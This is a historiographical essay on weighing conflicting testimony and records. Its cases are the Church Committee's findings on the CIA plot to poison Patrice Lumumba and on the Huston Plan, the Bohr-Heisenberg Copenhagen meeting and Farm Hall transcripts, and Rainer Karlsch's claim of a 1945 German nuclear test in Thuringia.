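An investigator faced with conflicting accounts should first sort the claims in each by kind. Dean's case supports a fair amount of trust in what a participant says about the general situation, such as that a plan existed for months and that certain people favoured it. It supports much less trust in the participant's memory of the gist of any one conversation, and very little in the exact words or the date. Two witnesses who disagree about what a president said in August may agree that his staff were pursuing the plan in September, and that agreement is stronger evidence than either version of the conversation. If the case that a project was stopped rests on one sentence spoken in one meeting, the investigator needs a record made at the time.

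The investigator should also find out when each witness first gave the account, to whom, and what had been published by then. Dean began his answer to Baker with "As I tried to describe in my statement" and then gave nearly the same account again. He was probably remembering the statement by then, so the repetition added no evidence. A detail that first appears after a document's release may come from the document. Early accounts are not always better, though. The early denials about the Jupiter missiles were false, and the truth came out after 26 years, from a man who had to admit he had concealed it. An admission against the witness's own interest deserves more weight than a denial that protects him, even if it comes much later.

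Where witnesses agree, the investigator should ask whether they shared a lawyer, attended the same conference or worked from the same briefing book. A shared mistake suggests that their accounts are not independent. If two witnesses give the same wrong date for a meeting, one probably got it from the other, or both got it from the same briefing book.

Finally, an apparent conflict between witnesses can disappear once we consider what each was in a position to know. Blanton writes that only Rusk and Kennedy knew of the Cordier plan. If so, a close aide who swore in 1986 that Kennedy had no such plan would have been honest but unable to know, and his denial would not weaken Rusk's letter. Much the same question arises about the conflicting testimony on the American plot to kill the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba. Conversely, scholars of Soviet military command disbelieved General Anatoly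 Gribkov when he said in Havana in 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had held tactical nuclear weapons. He had known the deployment plans perhaps better than anyone else there, and documents released later listed even more of these weapons than he had described.

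## Two plans examined by the Church Committee: the poisoning of Lumumba and the Huston Plan

The Senate created the Church Committee in January 1975, with Frank Church of Idaho as chairman, to examine what the American intelligence agencies had been doing. The committee heard witnesses under oath and could compare their testimony with cables that the CIA had never expected outsiders to read. Two of the plans it examined ended very differently. CIA officers prepared to poison Lumumba but never did, and nobody has produced an order calling the operation off. President Nixon approved the Huston Plan, a programme of domestic surveillance, in July 1970 and revoked it within days, but several of the practices it listed continued.

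### The committee's evidence and "plausible denial"

The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) is based on more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses, and on raw files from the agencies, the White House and presidential libraries. President Ford's administration assured the committee that it had produced all the relevant documents, but that assurance could not by itself show that nothing was missing. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, the White House also put intense pressure on the committee to withhold the report.

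The committee listed the weaknesses in its own evidence. Some of the events had happened fifteen years earlier, and several of the people who could have explained them were dead. Many witnesses remembered little until they had read documents from the time, so the senators often struggled to tell a refreshed memory from speculation. In 1967 Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, had commissioned an internal study of three other plots. He kept the study but had its working papers destroyed. The committee did find more records made at the time than it had expected on a subject like assassination. Where the evidence conflicted, it often set out both sides, because it was not a court and its main task was to recommend reforms.

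The most serious weakness was created deliberately, through the doctrine of "plausible denial". The CIA designed covert operations so that the United States could deny responsibility if they were discovered. The committee found that officials had extended the doctrine to hide the decisions of the president and his senior staff. A president could convey a wish indirectly, and subordinates could keep the details from him so that he could later deny knowing them. If no presidential order was found, the president might have given one that officials concealed, or the CIA might have gone ahead without one.

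Officials avoided putting such orders in writing, so it means very little that none turned up. Euphemism also makes it more likely that a document will be mistaken for such an order. The committee noticed that urgent language may have meant killing to officers experienced in covert work but not to other officials, so even a genuine document containing the word "eliminate" did not settle what its author meant.

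### The plan to poison Lumumba

Lumumba became prime minister when the Congo gained independence from Belgium on 30 June 1960. President Eisenhower's officials feared Lumumba would bring the country under Soviet influence. On 25 August Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant, told the Special Group, the small committee that supervised covert operations, that Eisenhower had "extremely strong feelings on the necessity for very straightforward action". The group agreed not to rule out any kind of activity that might help in "getting rid of Lumumba". The next day Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, cabled the agency's station in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa, that Lumumba's removal was "an urgent and prime objective". Dulles allowed the station officer to spend up to $100,000 and to act on his own authority if there was no time to consult headquarters.

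The next steps suggest a plan to kill Lumumba much more clearly than that cable, which could be read as an instruction to remove him from office. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, asked a CIA scientist to prepare biological material for killing an unnamed African leader. The committee called the scientist Joseph Scheider, an alias for Sidney Gottlieb. Scheider chose a biological agent from a list of those held at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. It was supposed to cause a potentially fatal disease found in that part of Africa. He packed it with hypodermic needles, rubber gloves and gauze masks.

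On 19 September Bissell and Bronson Tweedy, the head of the CIA's Africa Division, cabled the station officer to expect a visitor who would call himself "Joe from Paris". The committee called this officer Victor Hedgman, an alias for Larry Devlin. The cable carried the codeword PROP, which restricted it to four men at headquarters and to Hedgman alone in the Congo. Scheider met Hedgman on 26 September, gave him the poison and explained that it had to reach Lumumba's mouth, perhaps in food or on a toothbrush.

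Hedgman asked an agent whether he could get into Lumumba's kitchen or bathroom. By 17 October Hedgman had reported that the agent could not penetrate Lumumba's entourage. In the same cable he suggested that headquarters send a foreign-made rifle with a telescopic sight and a silencer. A month later he reported that Lumumba had not left his house for several weeks and had dismissed most of his servants. United Nations soldiers were guarding the house against attack, and Congolese soldiers were waiting outside to arrest him.

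The committee called its evidence of the plot solid, with good reason. Hedgman testified about events from fifteen years earlier without first reviewing the cables, and his account matched them, differing mainly in making him sound less eager than he had been. Tweedy denied knowing of a plot to poison Lumumba until he read cables he had signed or received, and even then he said he could not recall sending Scheider. Bissell could not remember the mission either but thought he had probably approved it. Without the cables, investigators would have had to decide whether to believe two subordinates who described a poisoning plot when their two superiors remembered none.

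Another witness, a senior officer whom the committee called Michael Mulroney, testified that Bissell had asked him in October 1960 to go to the Congo and kill Lumumba. He refused, and told Helms, then a senior officer in the same directorate, so that somebody would know he had objected. Helms thought it likely that the conversation took place. William Harvey, Mulroney's immediate superior, remembered hearing about the request from both Mulroney and Bissell. Bissell agreed that he had discussed the assassination with Mulroney, but at first he said the assignment was to investigate the possibility. The two men's accounts differed mainly on how far the project had gone when Bissell made the request.

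Tweedy similarly said that the whole operation had been "contingency planning", and that Hedgman had no authority to attempt a killing without going back to headquarters. All the CIA officers involved agreed that normal practice required a field officer to check back, but Dulles had made an exception for cases where time was short. The poison also counts against Tweedy's description, because it would soon lose its strength, and sending it to Africa made sense only if somebody might use it soon. Bissell conceded that it would have been unusual to send such a kit to a small station "unless planning for their use was quite far along". Tweedy replied that the CIA would have been remiss if an opportunity had arisen and it had not been ready. He was describing preparation, which doesn't establish whether anyone had given final approval.

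A genuine document can also mislead, as two cables that headquarters sent the station on 15 October show. In the first, sent through normal channels where other officers and embassy staff could see it, headquarters wrote that the only direct action the CIA could now support was to immobilise or arrest Lumumba. The second went through the PROP channel to Hedgman alone. In it, Tweedy wrote that the purpose he and Hedgman had discussed with Scheider "remains highest priority", and raised the possibility of a commando raid to abduct Lumumba. A historian who had only the first cable could have concluded that the CIA was not planning to kill him.

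### Whether Eisenhower ordered it

Several witnesses believed that the order came from the president, but most of them had no independent knowledge of it. Hedgman said he had asked Scheider on whose authority he was acting, and Scheider had named the president. Scheider relied on Bissell, who had spoken of "the highest authority". Bissell believed that Dulles's August cable was a roundabout way of saying that Eisenhower wanted Lumumba killed. All three accounts therefore depend on Dulles and provide little independent support for one another. Dulles and Eisenhower had both died in 1969.

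Robert Johnson, a National Security Council staff member, was in a better position to know because he had attended a council meeting on 18 August 1960, where he believed he heard Eisenhower order Lumumba's assassination. Other officials from Eisenhower's White House tended to contradict him in their testimony, and the records of the high-level meetings were ambiguous. Johnson was also recalling his impression of one remark fifteen years later, and Neisser's comparison of John Dean's testimony with the White House tapes suggests that memory is weak on that kind of detail. Gray's statement to the Special Group a week after the meeting is stronger evidence because somebody wrote it down at the time, but "straightforward action" could have meant a coup.

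The committee concluded that one could reasonably infer from the evidence that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but it did not find that he had, because of contrary testimony and unclear records. It thought Dulles had probably taken the president's strong words on 18 August as authority to kill. If so, Johnson and his colleagues could all have been honest, because Eisenhower could have spoken forcefully without mentioning murder, and Dulles could have understood this as an order even though others in the room did not.

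### What happened to the poison

Scheider and Hedgman gave conflicting accounts of how the poison ended up in the Congo River. Scheider recalled destroying it and throwing it in alone before he left the country on 5 October. Hedgman recalled locking it in his safe and disposing of it alone months later, after Congolese troops had imprisoned Lumumba in early December.

Hedgman's version has more support. Mulroney, who arrived on 3 November, remembered Hedgman telling him that there was "a virus in the safe". Mulroney had not seen the poison himself, so he was not an independent witness to what the safe contained. But his account shows that Hedgman believed in 1960 that he still had it, which makes it much less likely that Hedgman was misremembering in 1975. Hedgman had also cabled on 7 October that Scheider had left "certain items of continuing usefulness". Scheider suggested that these were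 the gloves, mask and syringe, kept in case somebody brought more poison, so even on his explanation the station was keeping the equipment for another attempt.

The conflict affects how long the station was able to poison Lumumba, but not whether it did. Both men said the poison went unused. Scheider added that it was unstable and had not been refrigerated, and that he and Hedgman had failed to find a secure agent with access to Lumumba. Their denials protected them, so they are weak evidence on their own. The cables are better evidence because Hedgman was still privately telling headquarters in October and November how hard it was to reach Lumumba, and he had no obvious reason to invent failures when reporting to people who wanted him to succeed. The best evidence is that a firing squad shot Lumumba nearly 1,000 miles from Léopoldville.

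It is much less clear that anybody stopped the operation. The committee found no evidence that the CIA terminated it before Lumumba died. Bissell thought he had wanted it "put very much on the back burner" after Mulroney refused, but he acknowledged that somebody might have continued it through other channels. If Bissell did suspend it, the suspension seems to have been brief. In November the CIA sent the Congo station an agent with a criminal past, code-named QJ/WIN. Mulroney had asked for him to help draw Lumumba out of UN protection. On 30 November headquarters told the station it was prepared to consider "direct action" by QJ/WIN in Stanleyville, the city Lumumba was then trying to reach. The committee thought this could have been an order to kill, though it found no clear evidence that QJ/WIN took part in any assassination attempt.

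The CIA did not poison Lumumba, but the evidence does not show that anyone decided against killing him. His guards and an agent's failure kept the CIA from reaching him, and then his Congolese enemies captured him. Saying only that "the plot was never carried out" is accurate, but it could mislead people into thinking the CIA had decided against it.

### The killing in Katanga

Lumumba left UN protection on 27 November 1960 to travel to Stanleyville. The army chief Joseph Mobutu, who had seized power in September, sent troops after him, and they captured him on the way. On 17 January 1961 the Congolese government put him and two of his supporters, Maurice Mpolo and Joseph Okito, on a plane to Katanga, a breakaway province whose leaders hated him. The Katangan authorities announced in February that villagers had killed the three men after they escaped. A United Nations commission did not believe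 this and concluded that Lumumba had died on the day he arrived, probably with the knowledge of the central government and at the behest of the Katangan authorities.

The officers closest to the poison plot all testified that they knew of no CIA part in Lumumba's death. The most striking document supporting their testimony is a message from the head of the CIA's base in Katanga. Two days after the flight, he thanked headquarters "for Patrice" and joked that with some warning he "would have baked a snake". He added that his sources had not told him about the flight in advance. An officer who had helped arrange the delivery would hardly have written this to colleagues who knew he was involved.

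The committee inferred too much from the cable, which it took to indicate that the CIA had not known of the decision to hand Lumumba to his enemies. By the committee's own account, a Congolese leader had told Hedgman on 14 January that the government would move Lumumba to Bakwanga, a town known as "the slaughterhouse" for the killings of his supporters there. Hedgman also acknowledged that some Congolese officials in close contact with the CIA "quite clearly knew" about the move to Katanga. One base chief's surprise is weak evidence about what a different station knew, because the agency had restricted its cables about the poison plot to five men.

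The ordinary cables have the same weakness. In January Hedgman urged "drastic steps" to keep Lumumba from returning to power, and the committee noted that one of his cables on the crisis did not refer to assassination, even indirectly. But he had sent it through the ordinary channel, where such a reference would not have appeared. The committee would have needed a complete set of restricted cables for January to conclude much from the omission.

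CIA officers had also worked towards the outcome in other ways. In September 1960 Hedgman urged a Congolese leader to arrange Lumumba's "arrest or other more permanent disposal". In November, after Lumumba slipped away, the station worked with the Congolese government to get roads blocked, though Hedgman said he was not much help in the capture. Mulroney refused to murder Lumumba but willingly planned to lure him out and hand him to the Congolese authorities. He thought there was a "very, very high probability" that they would execute him. He testified that Lumumba left before anyone tried the plan.

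In its detailed discussion of Lumumba's death, the committee said only that there was no evidentiary basis for concluding that the CIA had conspired in the transfer or was connected with the events in Katanga. In its opening summary it went further, stating that it does not appear that the United States "was in any way involved in the killing". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that Lumumba did not die through the poisoning plan, since different people killed him in a different place and by different means.

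### What later evidence changed

The committee's summary attributes the killing to "Congolese rivals". In 2001 a Belgian parliamentary inquiry found that Belgian ministers also bore moral responsibility for the events that led to Lumumba's death, according to Dnews' *Σε δίκη πρώην Ευρωπαίος Επίτροπος γα τη δολοφονία του πρώτου πρωθυπουργού*. The Greek news report describes the killers as Katangan separatists supported by Belgian mercenaries. In 2022 the Belgian prime minister, Alexander De Croo, repeated the admission of moral responsibility. He added that Belgian officials may not have intended to have Lumumba killed and that nobody had found evidence that they did. His statement raises the same difficulty as the American one, because the officials who sent a prisoner to his enemies could have expected his death without writing that they wanted it.

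Lumumba's children filed a criminal complaint against ten Belgians in 2011. On 17 March 2026 a Brussels court ordered the only survivor, the former diplomat Étienne Davignon, to stand trial. The charges concerned Lumumba's unlawful detention and transfer, the denial of a fair trial and degrading treatment. allAfrica's *Assassinat de Patrice Lumumba en 1961* (2026) reported that the family's lawyers cited diplomatic telexes as written proof. Davignon, who had been a trainee diplomat in 1960, denied wrongdoing and appealed. He died on 18 May, aged 93, before the appeal was decided, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Assassinat de Lumumba* (2026) reports that the family's lawyers will bring a civil case against the Belgian state. The order for trial was not a verdict, and no criminal court will now weigh the telexes and Davignon's defence. But the prosecutors treated the transfer as a possible crime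 in its own right, whoever fired the shots, whereas the Church Committee had concentrated on whether the CIA brought about the death.

American evidence has also shifted attention to the transfer. In 2013 the State Department published documents on the Congo that described the CIA's secret political programme there, including payments to Lumumba's opponents, much more fully than the committee had. Stuart Reid's *The Lumumba Plot* (2023) assigns the CIA considerably more responsibility than the committee did. In Reid's account, Devlin learned that the Congolese government was about to send Lumumba to his enemies, did not object, and was slow to tell Washington. The committee's report contains some of the evidence for this. Devlin heard of the plan on 14 January, but the cables the committee cites for that conversation are dated 17 January, the day Lumumba died.

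Reid's argument concerns Devlin's failure to act, which is very hard to document because letting something happen doesn't require a cable. The lack of any record of CIA participation is fairly good evidence that the agency did not charter the plane or supply the soldiers, since either would have required money and messages, but it is almost no evidence about whether Devlin could have saved Lumumba by protesting. The later work therefore doesn't undermine the committee's findings about the poison, but it does make the committee's summary of the American role in Lumumba's death look too generous.

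### The Huston Plan

For the Huston Plan, unlike the Lumumba plot, there was a clear order to stop. In June 1970, amid campus protests and bombings, President Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA and two military intelligence agencies to review how the government gathered intelligence on domestic radicals. Tom Charles Huston, a young White House aide, used their report to recommend lifting restrictions so that the agencies could open private mail, break into buildings, plant more listening devices, monitor Americans' international communications and recruit more informants on campuses. Huston warned that some of this was illegal.

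Nixon approved the recommendations, and Huston informed the agencies in a memorandum sent on 23 July. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected and took his case to the attorney general, John Mitchell, who persuaded Nixon to reverse the decision. The White House recalled the memorandum five days after sending it. Nixon described the approval and its withdrawal in a public statement in May 1973.

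Nixon's formal permission lasted less than a week, and the evidence that it was revoked is about as good as investigators can expect. It includes a written approval, an objector whose identity and reason are known, and a recall that reached the agencies holding the memorandum.

The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) examined the Huston Plan, and the committee found that several of the plan's surveillance practices had begun before Nixon approved them and continued after he withdrew his approval. The CIA had been opening mail in New York since the 1950s. The agencies had told Nixon in their report that covert mail opening had been discontinued, but it was still going on when he approved it, and the CIA continued it after he changed his mind. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications,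 was already selecting messages to and from Americans on a watch list.

In September 1970 the FBI revived one of the proposals by lowering the minimum age of its informants from 21 to 18, which allowed it to recruit many more students. Hoover had the authority to do this without Nixon's memorandum. An investigator who looked only for actions taken under the Huston Plan would miss the mail opening, which began before the plan, and the student informants, whom the FBI authorised separately.

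The revocation of an order is good evidence that a practice ended only if the practice depended on the order. Suppose an agency that began a practice because of an order would stop in 90 per cent of cases when the order was revoked, while an agency that was already doing it without permission would stop in only 10 per cent. An investigator who knows the order was revoked but thinks the two situations equally likely should put the chance that the practice stopped at 50 per cent. Finding out when the practice began would change that figure more than finding another copy of the revocation notice.

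The committee's wider inquiry gives little reason to assume that the agencies waited for permission. Its report *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that officials often did not consider the legal questions raised by domestic intelligence programmes, and at other times intentionally disregarded them. Officials willing to act without legal authority may also continue after a president withdraws approval.

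An investigator needs records of such an activity itself to establish that it ended. For mail opening, these would include the last dates on the copied letters, staff records showing that the people who opened them were reassigned, and the post office's records of the mail it handed over. The CIA's New York programme ended in February 1973, two and a half years after Nixon recalled the Huston Plan, when the chief postal inspector refused to keep supplying mail without higher-level approval.

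## Whether Germany chose not to build an atomic bomb, and whether it tested one

Historians of Germany's wartime nuclear research have no document as clear as Nixon's recall of the Huston Plan. They agree that Germany had no bomb like the two the United States dropped on Japan, but they disagree about why. After the war some German physicists suggested that they had held back because they did not want Hitler to have such a weapon. In 2005 the Berlin historian Rainer Karlsch claimed that a small group of German scientists had tested a nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945. Evidence about the physicists' motives seldom bears on whether this test took place, and vice versa.

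### The decisions of 1942

German scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the army started a uranium project when war broke out the following September. Karlsch and Walker (2005), in *New light on Hitler's bomb*, say the project had a few dozen scientists, many of them part-time. The scientists had two possible routes to a bomb. One was uranium-235, the explosive kind, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which forms inside a running nuclear reactor and which chemists can extract fairly easily.

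By February 1942 the army's weapons officials understood both routes to a bomb. In a report based on all the project's classified work, they estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive material. Three months earlier, the Allies had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms.

The army wanted only weapons that would be ready in time to affect the war. That same month Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, lectured to politicians, officers and industrialists. He told them that uranium-235 would make an explosive "of unimaginable potency" and that a reactor could produce another, but stressed how difficult the work would be. By the summer the army had handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June Heisenberg spoke again, before Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and mentioned nuclear explosives in a single understated sentence. Speer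 wrote in his memoirs that he gave up on a bomb that autumn, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years.

The army and Speer each declined to move from laboratory work to industrial production, but the scientists kept building experimental reactors with secure funding. Heisenberg's group stacked uranium in layers, while a rival group under the army physicist Kurt Diebner got better results with a lattice of uranium cubes. Heisenberg adopted the cubes for his last experiment, at Haigerloch in south-west Germany, which never produced a self-sustaining reaction.

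According to *How Close Was Hitler to the A-Bomb?* (Wiegrefe, 2005), the American project employed 125,000 people, and its uranium plant covered an area the size of Frankfurt. Nobody has found a comparable German plant. This is a rare case in which finding nothing is close to proof, because nobody could have hidden a plant that size from the Allied armies that occupied Germany. The evidence that Germany did not build a Hiroshima-type bomb is therefore excellent, but it doesn't show whether the physicists wanted to build one.

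### Two memories of one conversation

Much of the argument about motive concerns Heisenberg's visit to occupied Copenhagen from 15 to 21 September 1941. He had worked there in the 1920s with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and had become almost a member of Bohr's family. During the visit he spoke to Bohr privately about atomic weapons, and Bohr was upset. AIP's *Bohr-Heisenberg Meeting* notes that neither man made a record of the conversation at the time.

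Heisenberg described his wartime conversation with Bohr in a January 1957 letter to the journalist Robert Jungk, which appears in full in *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*. He wrote that by the autumn of 1941 his group knew a bomb was possible but would take an enormous technical effort. He thought this gave the physicists influence, because they could truthfully tell their government either that a bomb would probably come too late or that an all-out effort might produce one in time. He recalled asking Bohr whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime. Bohr seemed startled and asked whether he really believed fission could be used in weapons. Heisenberg said it could in principle, but that one could hope the effort would be too great for this war. He then asked whether physicists everywhere might agree not to attempt a bomb, and Bohr thought that hopeless.

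In his letter to Jungk, Heisenberg warned that his own memory might be wrong and that his wording could not be accurate. Jungk printed only part of the letter in later editions of *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. In American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, the historian of science Gerald Holton points out that Bohr was therefore reacting to an incomplete version of the letter.

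Bohr read the extract in the Danish edition of 1957 and drafted a reply that he never sent, which was found in his copy of the book after his death. It is the earliest of the eleven documents in the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*. The family had meant to keep them closed until 2012 but made them public in February 2002. Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had spoken "in a manner that could only give me the firm impression" that Germany was doing everything it could, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons, as quoted in UNH Magazine's *Uncertainty Principle*. Physics World reported that Bohr also remembered Heisenberg arguing that the Danes should cooperate because Germany was bound to win. In his last drafts, as Holton shows, Bohr asked who had authorised Heisenberg to raise such a dangerous subject. He suggested that Heisenberg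 might have forgotten what he thought when a German victory still seemed likely.

Heisenberg and Bohr both misdated their meeting. Heisenberg put it around the end of October, and Bohr gave wrong dates repeatedly. They also disagreed about where they had talked, with Heisenberg remembering an evening walk and Bohr remembering his own office. But they agreed that Heisenberg had raised the subject and called a bomb possible, and that Bohr was alarmed. Gottstein (2002), in *New insights?*, considers the two accounts complementary, and on those points they are. John Dean's testimony also suggests trusting witnesses more on such broad matters than on wording. But historians most want to know what Heisenberg was trying to achieve, and he had good reason to remember his aims favorably.

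The earliest document is a letter that Heisenberg wrote to his wife during the visit, which The New York Review of Books published in 2003. He did not mention bombs, but this means little because he had the censors in mind and promised to tell her everything when he got home. He wrote that he had found himself defending the German system in political conversations at Bohr's house, and that on the last evening Bohr read aloud and he played a Mozart sonata. Whatever Bohr felt later, the two men had apparently not broken off relations that week. The letter may also explain why Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the younger physicist who travelled with Heisenberg, later mistakenly placed the talk with Bohr on Langelinie, a harbour promenade. According to the letter, Weizsäcker himself walked there with Heisenberg.

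Other papers from 1941 came to light in Russian archives. After an earlier visit to Copenhagen that March, Weizsäcker reported to the army that Bohr did not know the Germans were working on fission, adding that "of course, I encouraged him in this belief". In the same year he drafted a patent application that described a plutonium bomb. When his institute resubmitted the application in November, it no longer mentioned a bomb. Karlsch and Walker suggest that either the physicists' enthusiasm had cooled or Germany's prospects of a quick victory had faded. The papers show that Weizsäcker was willing to help the army in March, but not why he or his colleagues removed the references to a bomb in November.

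### The recordings at Farm Hall

In the second half of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, they were astonished, because they had believed they were ahead of the Allies. The government released the transcripts in 1992.

That evening Weizsäcker suggested that the German physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said he did not believe this. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on a bomb. He seems to have meant the nerve to stake so much on an uncertain result, rather than any moral objection to building the bomb.

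The recordings were made within hours of the news, before anyone had published a memoir, and the other men in the room knew enough to contradict a false account, as Hahn did. The men had little idea that the British were listening. When Diebner wondered about microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. But they still had one another to persuade, and they could already foresee being asked at home why they had failed Germany and why they had worked for Hitler. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on the uranium project, wrote in 1959 that his companions had developed a "version" over meals in which they had never really wanted the bomb. He said that Weizsäcker led these discussions and that he himself heard no ethical argument. Laue was relying on memory fourteen years later, but the transcripts show Weizsäcker trying out the idea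 on the first evening.

The transcripts also contradict part of Heisenberg's later account. In November 1956 he told Jungk that the difference between a reactor and a bomb had been completely clear to the group, and that he believed they had worked out a bomb's approximate size the next day. The transcripts show that his first estimate of the uranium needed was about a tonne, which was far too high, and that he presented a good estimate on 14 August, eight days after the news.

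### Four readings of the same physicists

The American writer Thomas Powers has made the fullest case that Heisenberg held back deliberately. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993) he argued that Heisenberg used the difficulty of the work to steer the authorities away from a bomb. He relies partly on a message that Fritz Reiche, a physicist who had just escaped from Germany, brought to the United States in April 1941. In it, a colleague in Berlin reported that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what success would mean. Powers argues in The New York Review of Books that Heisenberg persuaded officials in 1942 that a bomb was too big, too expensive and too uncertain, and he gives this more weight than anything Heisenberg said in Copenhagen.

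Paul Lawrence Rose reached almost the opposite conclusion in 1998. He thought that Heisenberg did not understand how a bomb worked and sympathised with the regime's war, and that the moral story was invented later to cover a scientific failure. Rose's best evidence is Heisenberg's estimate at Farm Hall that a bomb would need about a tonne of uranium. However, the army's report of February 1942 contains a sound estimate of the amount needed, and Weizsäcker's patent draft describes a plutonium bomb correctly. Heisenberg may never have done the calculation himself, or may have forgotten it, but it is hard to maintain that his colleagues were ignorant.

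Mark Walker attributes most of what happened to the decisions of 1942. Officials asked whether a bomb could affect the war, concluded that it could not, and let the scientists continue their research. In his article with Karlsch, he wrote that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were ambivalent. They held out the prospect of nuclear weapons to powerful Nazis, but "did not try as hard as they could" to make them.

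Walker had also found that Heisenberg made his wartime trips to occupied countries as a representative of the German office for cultural propaganda. In *A Historical Perspective on Copenhagen*, Heisenberg's biographer David Cassidy (2000) builds on this by placing the visit to Bohr among these other trips. On several of them, Heisenberg reportedly made remarks that pained his foreign colleagues. If so, his defence of Germany in Copenhagen was typical of him, and anyone who argues that he went there as a secret peacemaker has to explain the other trips too.

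The main difficulty for Powers is that Heisenberg was right when he told Speer that a bomb would take too long. Gottstein argues in Heisenberg's defence that by late 1941 he was convinced nobody in Germany could build one within the next few years. A physicist who wanted to deny Hitler a bomb would have given Speer this advice, and so would one who merely believed it. Suppose the first would have given it 95 times in 100 and the second 90 times. Learning that Heisenberg gave it would then raise the probability of deliberate restraint from 0.3 to only about 0.31.

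Better evidence would be something useful that Heisenberg knew and kept from the officials. Plutonium was the obvious candidate, since it offered a way to make a bomb without separating uranium, but he told them about it in February 1942. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein points out that he had not told Bohr. Powers could reply that the army already knew about plutonium, so Heisenberg would have gained nothing by omitting it. Even so, the disclosure counts against the idea that he was concealing the route to a bomb. His reluctance may have been real, but nobody tested it, because no official ordered him to build a bomb.

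### The claim of a test in Thuringia

Karlsch's book *Hitlers Bombe* appeared in March 2005. He accepted that Heisenberg's circle had not come close to a bomb and looked instead at Diebner's group, which had the support of Walther Gerlach, the physicist in charge of the uranium project from 1944. According to Karlsch, the group built a device in which ordinary explosives, arranged in a hollow shape, compressed a little enriched uranium and some fusion fuel. He believed the group tested it at the army training ground at Ohrdruf in March 1945, killing several hundred prisoners.

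His best evidence is two reports by the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. *Für und Wider „Hitlers Bombe“* (Karlsch and Petermann, 2007) reproduces them at length. In November 1944 an agent reported that the Germans were preparing to test a new bomb in Thuringia. On 23 March 1945 the GRU reported to Stalin that two large explosions had taken place there. According to the report, they felled trees up to 600 metres away, killed prisoners at the centre, burned others, and produced "a strong radioactive effect". The report described the bomb as a sphere 130 centimetres across, weighing two tonnes and probably containing uranium-235.

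These records were made at the time, and most critics should have dealt with them more fully. But the Russian authorities have never named the agent, so nobody knows whether he saw an explosion or only heard about one. His earlier report mentioned a plan to evacuate the local population, which Karlsch himself thinks was probably a rumour. The road-building the agent noticed was probably part of the work on a new headquarters for Hitler in the same area.

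The other witnesses are weaker. Werner Grothmann, chief adjutant to the SS leader Heinrich Himmler, gave interviews in 2001 and 2002, when he was in his mid-eighties. He said that Himmler had called for champagne after a private talk with Hans Kammler, the SS general responsible for new weapons, and had spoken of a weapon nobody could resist. Himmler's diary records meetings with Kammler on 6 and 13 March 1945 but not what they discussed, and Grothmann was not in the room. Himmler's doctor had published similar remarks in 1947. Local people also described an explosion, but mostly decades later, and Karlsch now treats their accounts as supplementary at best.

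Karlsch and Petermann argue that these sources arose independently and agree on the blast, the heat, the radioactivity and the casualties. However, Russian publications had mentioned the Soviet documents since 1998, so Grothmann's account may not be independent if he or his interviewer had heard of them. In the same volume, a physicist estimates that the explosion was equal to about 100 tonnes of TNT, too powerful for a conventional bomb. He based this estimate on the damage witnesses described, so it can be no more reliable than their accounts.

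Two of the men who would have known about a test, Diebner and Gerlach, were at Farm Hall, and neither mentions one in the transcripts. This is only moderate evidence against Karlsch, because they had reason to hide the killing of prisoners even from their colleagues. It is still better evidence than a denial in a memoir, because neither man knew he was being recorded.

A more serious objection, made in a German review of the book, *Hitlers Bombe?*, is that the device needed enriched uranium and nobody has shown where it came from. Karlsch and Petermann concede that no one has found an enrichment plant. They reply that a small device could have used a few hundred grams, and that a former Soviet weapons designer told them 40 per cent enrichment would have been enough. By their own account, even that would have taken numerous centrifuges and many hundreds of passes. If anyone built and ran those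 machines, there should be evidence of it, such as orders, technicians or wreckage.

### What the soil could show

In February 2006 Germany's national metrology institute, the PTB, announced its measurements of eight soil samples that the television channel ZDF had supplied from Ohrdruf. Strahlentelex (2006), a newsletter on radiation, reported the results. The scientists found only one artificial radioactive substance, caesium-137, at levels normal for Germany. They attributed it to the atmospheric bomb tests of the 1950s and 1960s and to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The proportion of uranium-235 was natural, within the margin of error. The PTB called this "no finding" for a nuclear explosion, but added that no analysis of spot samples could disprove the claim.

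A rough calculation shows that the chance of detecting a test from caesium in the soil depended heavily on the type of device. Fission produces caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a quarter of the radioactivity from any caesium deposited in March 1945 would have remained in 2006. If fission had supplied all the force of a 100-tonne explosion and all the caesium had fallen within one square kilometre, the ground there would still have given about 160,000 becquerels (atomic decays per second) per square metre, compared with a few thousand in ordinary German soil. If fission had supplied only one tonne of the 100, the figure would have been about 1,600, which the patchy fallout from Chernobyl could easily hide. Wind would have lowered both figures.

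Karlsch's claim covers this whole range. When the book came out, The New York Sun's *New Book Suggests Nazis Tested Crude Nuclear Device* reported his theory that a device had failed to achieve fission but scattered radioactive particles. Two years later he and Petermann wrote of a successful test, meaning an explosion that released both energy and radioactivity. A failed device might have left only a little enriched uranium in the soil, mixed with the uranium that all soil contains.

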